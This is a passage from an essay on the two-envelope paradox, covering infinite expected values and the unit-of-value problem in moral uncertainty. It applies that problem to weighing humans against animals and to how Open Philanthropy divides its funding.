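Suppose A contains a dollars, where a is more than 1. The other envelope then contains a/2 or 2a. The pair a/2 and a is one and a half times as likely as the pair a and 2a, so B contains a/2 with probability 3/5 and 2a with probability 2/5. Its conditional expectation is

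(3/5)(a/2) + (2/5)(2a) = 1.1a.

If A contains $1, B must contain $2. So whatever amount A contains, the expected value of B given that amount is at least 10 percent higher. The objection from Jackson, Menzies and Oppy doesn't apply, because this calculation uses the correct odds rather than even odds.

The expected value of the smaller amount is 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + ..., which is infinite because the terms keep growing. Both conditional expectations of the amount in A are therefore infinite too, and the condition can't block the argument. Schwitzgebel and Dever don't claim that it can. In their draft, they assume a finite number of outcomes for the proof and say in a note that infinite expectations need "a very different treatment".

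Adding up the last column of the earlier table from the top shows what has changed. The running total is 1/6, then 1/3, then 2/3, and the loss at $8 brings it back to zero. For Broome's distribution, the running totals are 1/6, 2/9, 8/27 and so on, each a third larger than the last. If there were a largest amount, the loss there would cancel everything gained so far, but Broome's distribution has no largest amount, so no such loss occurs.

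According to Clark and Shackel, Broome likened the puzzle to the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected value but nobody would pay a huge sum to take it. David Chalmers attributed the puzzle to "the strange behaviour of infinity". If both envelopes have an infinite expected value, adding a finite gain makes no difference. Under one principle, you should choose an option if it has the higher expected value in every event of a partition. Ackermans reports that Chalmers later suggested this principle fails when the overall expected gain is undefined. Ackermans doubts that the principle is valid at all.

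Clark and Shackel don't think infinite expected values are enough to explain the paradox. They give another distribution in which the envelopes have infinite expected values, but the running total of the gains from switching approaches 7/12 of a dollar. They blame the way the argument for switching groups the cases. When cases are grouped by the amount in A, every running total includes a gain whose matching loss comes later, but when they are grouped by the total in the two envelopes, each gain is next to its matching loss and every running total is zero. Clark and Shackel hold that only the grouping by total is correct, because the two envelopes are interchangeable.

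Meacham and Weisberg (2003) objected that the expected value of B − A is undefined here and that decision theory therefore doesn't rank switching against keeping. Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, reply with a variant in which somebody fills A first and then fills B with half or double that amount, with probabilities that depend on the amount in A. They say that you should switch in the variant but not in the original, and that a calculation must reflect how the envelopes were filled.

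This is hard to accept, because their variant gives every combination of amounts the same probability as the original does. In both, for example, the probability that A contains $2 and B contains $4 is 1/6. If only the money matters, a person should not prefer to switch in one case and be indifferent in the other. Ali's case is different because the coin toss changes the probabilities.

Ackermans has a simpler explanation. Averaging the gains amount by amount measures how much you should expect to want B after looking in A. If A has an infinite expected value, any amount you find there falls short of that value, so you will want to switch whatever you see. It doesn't follow that you should switch before looking, and if you looked in B instead, you would want A.

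## The same calculation in disputes about moral weight

The 25 percent gain from switching has a counterpart in ethics. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the money or time they give, so they often have to choose between very different beneficiaries, such as humans and farmed chickens. Many are unsure which moral theory is right, a problem called moral uncertainty. An obvious response is to average an action's value over the theories, as one would average a gamble's value over its outcomes.

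### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik shows how this can go wrong in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, written between 2013 and 2018. Two elephants and a human are about to feel a temporary pain. You can press one button to spare the human or another to spare both elephants, but not both buttons. You are evenly divided between two theories of moral weight, which is how much a being's welfare counts relative to some standard. Under one, all animals count equally. Under the other, they count in proportion to brain size, and an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human. (The quarter comes from an outdated count of neurons, which Tomasik keeps for the sake of the example.)

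If the human is the unit of value, sparing the human is worth 1 under both theories. Sparing the elephants is worth 2 if animals count equally and 1/2 if brain size matters. The average is 5/4, so sparing the elephants has the higher expected value. But if the pair of elephants is the unit, sparing the human is worth 1/2 under the first theory and 2 under the second. That average is also 5/4, so now sparing the human has the higher expected value.

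Schwitzgebel and Dever's equal-expectation condition fits this case, although they wrote about money and Tomasik doesn't discuss it. The condition allows a unit to be used in the calculation if it has the same expected value under each theory. The first calculation is therefore sound if the human's pain matters equally under both theories, and the second is sound if the elephants' pain does. They can't both be sound, because the elephants' pain matters twice as much as the human's under one theory and half as much under the other.

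Suppose we could put both theories on one scale, where sparing the human is worth 1 and sparing the elephants is worth 2 if animals count equally. The right choice then depends on how much sparing the human is worth on that scale if brain size matters.

| Human, if brain size matters | Elephants, if brain size matters | Average for human | Average for elephants | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
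| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | Elephants |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Equal |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Human |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500.5 | 251 | Human |

The first row holds the human's value fixed and the third holds the elephants' value fixed. The second is most like the envelopes, since under either theory one option is worth 1 and the other 2. The last row is Tomasik's own example of how far rescaling can go.

With money, you can find out which row you are in, because both envelopes contain dollars. Moral theories have no such shared unit. If you multiply every value in a theory by 1,000, it still recommends the same actions, so you can't tell from the theory itself which row you are in. You need a common scale to ask whether the human's pain has the same expected value under both theories, and the dispute is over whether such a scale exists. Tomasik regards this as the old problem of comparing one person's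 utility with another's.

The same thing happens without any animals. Jim has a mostly happy life and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. On one theory, his happiness is worth +10 and his suffering −1. On the other, his suffering outweighs his happiness ten to one, which you could write as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. If you give the two theories equal credence, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5 written the first way and +4.05 written the second.

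One remedy is the zero-one rule, which sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 under every theory. Sparing the elephants then achieves 2/3 of what is possible if animals count equally and 1/3 if brain size matters. Sparing the human reverses these fractions, so both buttons average 1/2. This rule in effect uses the total as its unit, as Nalebuff's readers did with the envelopes. The total was a safe unit there, but the total at stake may differ between moral theories. Tomasik also rejects the rule as a general solution. If you were unsure whether only your own welfare mattered or that of all animals, following the rule would probably mean acting selfishly, because it is much easier to improve your own welfare by a large fraction.

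You could also combine the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. The geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1, so you would be indifferent whichever unit you used. The researcher Carl Shulman, who suggested the two-envelope comparison to Tomasik, objects that this can give absurd results. If you compare humanity's eight billion people with one person on eleven measures of mass per head and one of total mass, the geometric mean makes humanity only about seven times as massive as one person.

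### Uncertainty about facts

Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when you are sure what you value and unsure only about the facts. Suppose you care about pleasure, and measure it by how fast neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. You know that a human scores 1, and you think two elephants together are equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants are then worth an expected 1.25 humans, and you can't reverse the argument. This is Ali's situation, in which the coin toss changes the amount in B but not the amount in A.

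So it matters whether your uncertainty is empirical or normative. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, uses fish as an example. Whether fish can suffer as intensely as we do is an empirical question, and whether their suffering is as bad in itself as ours is a normative one.

Michael St. Jules, who used to share Tomasik's doubts, argued in 2024 that much of our uncertainty about animals is empirical and that we should therefore hold the value of human welfare fixed. We know pain from our own experience and are unsure how far other animals have something like it. If we learned that the human brain had 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, our headaches wouldn't matter any less. Commenting on Shiller's 2024 post *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, St. Jules quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a report on animal consciousness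 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser describes spraining an ankle at soccer, feeling the pain five seconds later, and thinking "whatever this is, I sure hope nothing like it happens to fish".

If this is right, human pain meets the equal-expectation condition, because its value doesn't depend on which theory of pain is correct, but chicken pain doesn't meet it. St. Jules adds that a chicken might not matter at all, in which case the unit would be zero and a human would be worth infinitely many chickens.

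But human experience provides more than one unit. You might think it equally likely that a certain pain matters half as much or twice as much as a certain frustrated wish, and then the expected value of each is again 5/4 of the other. St. Jules accepts this, and would do the calculation separately for each human reference point and combine the results by a method that needs no common scale. He expects animals to do fairly well on most of these reference points, since many of the reasons for helping humans have a fair chance of applying to animals with some force.

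Philosophers have defended comparisons between theories on similar grounds. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), Tarsney looks for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison, even if Kantianism and utilitarianism can't be compared. Aboodi considers a person with conflicting intuitions who builds each moral hypothesis from a consistent subset of them, using the same unit of value throughout. This would help with the elephants if you started from a firm judgement about human pain and were unsure how to extend it. But if each neuron matters under one theory and each individual under the other, the theories have no obvious common unit.

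### Rethink Priorities' weights

The research group Rethink Priorities has estimated the moral weights of several farmed species. The group combines several models that use evidence such as brain size and behaviour to estimate how much each species can feel. Shiller argues that Tomasik's problem mostly doesn't affect these estimates. The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, so the models differ on facts rather than values. One set of models, about higher and lower pleasures, had an explicitly moral rationale, but removing that set would make little difference. In every model a human counts as 1, and 0 stands for not existing as a being with welfare. Shiller thinks this is legitimate because how bad a pricked finger feels doesn't depend on which model is right.

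Shulman disagrees, and uses an elephant and a fruit fly to illustrate the problem. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that moral weight is proportional to the number of neural computations that a reward or punishment changes, and that the elephant has a million times as many. If the fly is worth 1, this possibility alone gives the elephant an expected weight of 10,000. But if the elephant is worth 1, the same possibility hardly reduces the fly's expected weight. Rethink Priorities fixed the value of the larger-brained human, and Shulman thinks this largely settled the result in advance.

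Rethink Priorities replied that more neurons could also mean less intense feelings, because a more intelligent animal may not need such strong pain to avoid danger. St. Jules doubts that the number of changed computations matters, since this kind of learning happens unconsciously and you could block it without changing how an experience feels. These replies make Shulman's hypothesis less likely, but they don't show which unit to use. If the hypothesis is about how strongly an elephant or a fly feels, we can reasonably measure both against human feelings. If it says that extra computation matters even when the feeling is the same, fixing the human's value assumes that human pain matters equally whether or not the hypothesis is true.

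Shulman and Tomasik have also suggested that the word "suffering" is partly evaluative, so even all the physical facts might not settle which states count as suffering. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens, because chickens are more likely to share whatever underlies our own consciousness.

### The alien's point of view

An alien could use the same argument to fix the value of its own welfare. In the comments on Shiller's post, the user titotal imagines a human and an alien who can rescue either the human's companion or the alien's. Moral worth in the example is proportional to the number of neurons. The human's species has N neurons, and the human thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the aliens have N/10, a 50 percent chance that they have N and a 25 percent chance that they have 10N. The expected number is 3.025N, so the human should save the alien's companion.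 The alien reasons the same way and wants to save the human's companion.

Shiller admits that such results are a bit weird but answers that the two have different evidence, because each knows only its own experience. St. Jules compares them to two utilitarians who disagree about what welfare is, and says they could make a deal to avoid wasting effort. Neither reply works well for titotal's example, because a neuron count is a physical quantity that you can't feel. The mistake is more likely in the probabilities. If only a limited range of neuron counts is plausible, a species near the top of that range should expect others to have fewer, just as you should keep an envelope containing $8 when the largest possible pair is $4 and $8.

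Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, makes the objection more precise. Imagine a person with no memory of any experience, who thinks an alien's welfare might be worth half as much as a human's, the same, or twice as much. This person has no reason to favour either, and so would accept a penny to switch from helping an alien to helping a human. The person then has some human experiences, takes them as the unit of value, and pays two pennies to switch back, losing a penny overall in a way that was predictable from the start.

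Shiller replies that the person can't reasonably keep the same odds no matter what the experiences are like. Doing so would require expecting from the start that alien experience has more value, or giving every possible value of human experience a probability of zero. This is the open version of the two-envelope puzzle, in which you learn something about the other envelope from the amount you find. St. Jules adds that no human has ever been in this person's position, because we learned what welfare is from our own.

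Finnveden accepts the mathematics but points out that it requires a step nobody seems to have taken. You would have to say how good or bad you expected experience to be before you had any, and then whether your own was better or worse than that. He doubts that this makes sense. His objection reveals a gap in the case for using human welfare as the unit. Knowing your own pain gives you a fixed unit, but once you know it, a ratio of 2 may no longer be as likely as a ratio of 1/2.

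### Multiplier arguments

The choice of unit can affect where large sums go. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* quotes a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, that campaigns to improve the lives of hens cost about one cent per hen-life-year. By that estimate, if a year of a hen's life is worth as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best charities for humans. If humans count 10 to 100 times as much as hens, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good per dollar. Emily Oehlsen, who led the organisation's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, later put the gap between the best remaining opportunities for animals and for humans at less than a factor of ten.

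People can use figures like these to make what one critic calls a multiplier argument. If an option would be 500 times as good as another under assumptions you find 50 percent likely, it seems its expected value must be at least 250 times as high, unless it does harm when the assumptions are false. The critic gives the following counterexample, which Nick Laing quotes in the comments on Shiller's post.

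| | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism is true (50%) | 1 | 500 |
| Hedonism is false (50%) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average | 500.5 | 250.5 |

Animal welfare is 500 times as good as global health if hedonism is true, yet global health has about twice the expected value. The multiplier argument uses global health as its unit, but that unit is worth 1 if hedonism is true and 1,000 in the other case, so the unit badly fails the equal-expectation condition. The critic's reason for the difference was that he was unsure whether the people he helped to save had more pleasure than pain in their lives, but confident that they wanted to live. If only pleasure and pain counted, he would have much less reason to save them.

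Shiller answers that a theory can value other things without giving pain less weight. Suppose the second theory counts pain exactly as hedonism does but also values human flourishing. Animal welfare is then worth 500 under both theories, while global health is worth 1 under hedonism and 1,000 under the second theory. The averages are nearly equal, at 500 and 500.5, and this time animal welfare is the safe unit. This doesn't contradict St. Jules, because his argument is about human experiences such as pain, which may be worth the same under both theories even if a human life is not.

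### Dividing the money

Karnofsky addressed the problem in a 2018 update on how Open Philanthropy divides its funds. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a chicken counts 1 percent as much as a human and a 50 percent chance that it doesn't count at all. If the human is the unit, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5 percent of a human's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, and even a 10 percent credence in the second possibility would favour helping humans in almost every case. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it. He thought the two views about chickens might have no common unit.

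Karnofsky's solution was to divide the money into "buckets" and spend each one according to a different outlook. This was partly because a single scale would probably have sent nearly all the money meant for near-term good to animals, and partly because he wanted to be able to take exceptional opportunities. In his example, reforms for hens do the equivalent of 5 human life-years of good per dollar, and a typical top charity for humans achieves one life-year per $500. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would achieve 2 life-years per dollar. The treatment is 1,000 times better than the usual options for humans, but a funder using a single scale would turn it down because the hen reforms are better still. Karnofsky thought a funder who takes both outlooks seriously should pay for the treatment.

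Tomasik's preferred method is similar. He imagines a moral parliament in his own head, with one faction that counts a chicken as 2/3 of a human and another that counts it as 1/10. The factions bargain over how to divide the resources instead of averaging their weights to about 0.38. Shulman doesn't think the problem counts against helping animals in general. He favours more spending on animal welfare at the margin because so few donors support it, and mainly objects to the high weights given to very small animals.

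In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that the right procedure depends on whether the theories only rank the options or also measure how much better one is than another, and on whether those measurements can be compared between theories. For theories that measure differences but share no scale, they discuss variance voting, which rescales each theory's values so that the spread is the same for every theory.

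But avoiding comparisons can lead to worse choices. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022) that following the theory you find most credible can lead to a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory you give any credence. Methods that rescale theories by their variance have the same problem. Karnofsky's buckets might avoid some of these losses, because he proposed allowing trades between them and moving money to whichever bucket has unusually good opportunities.
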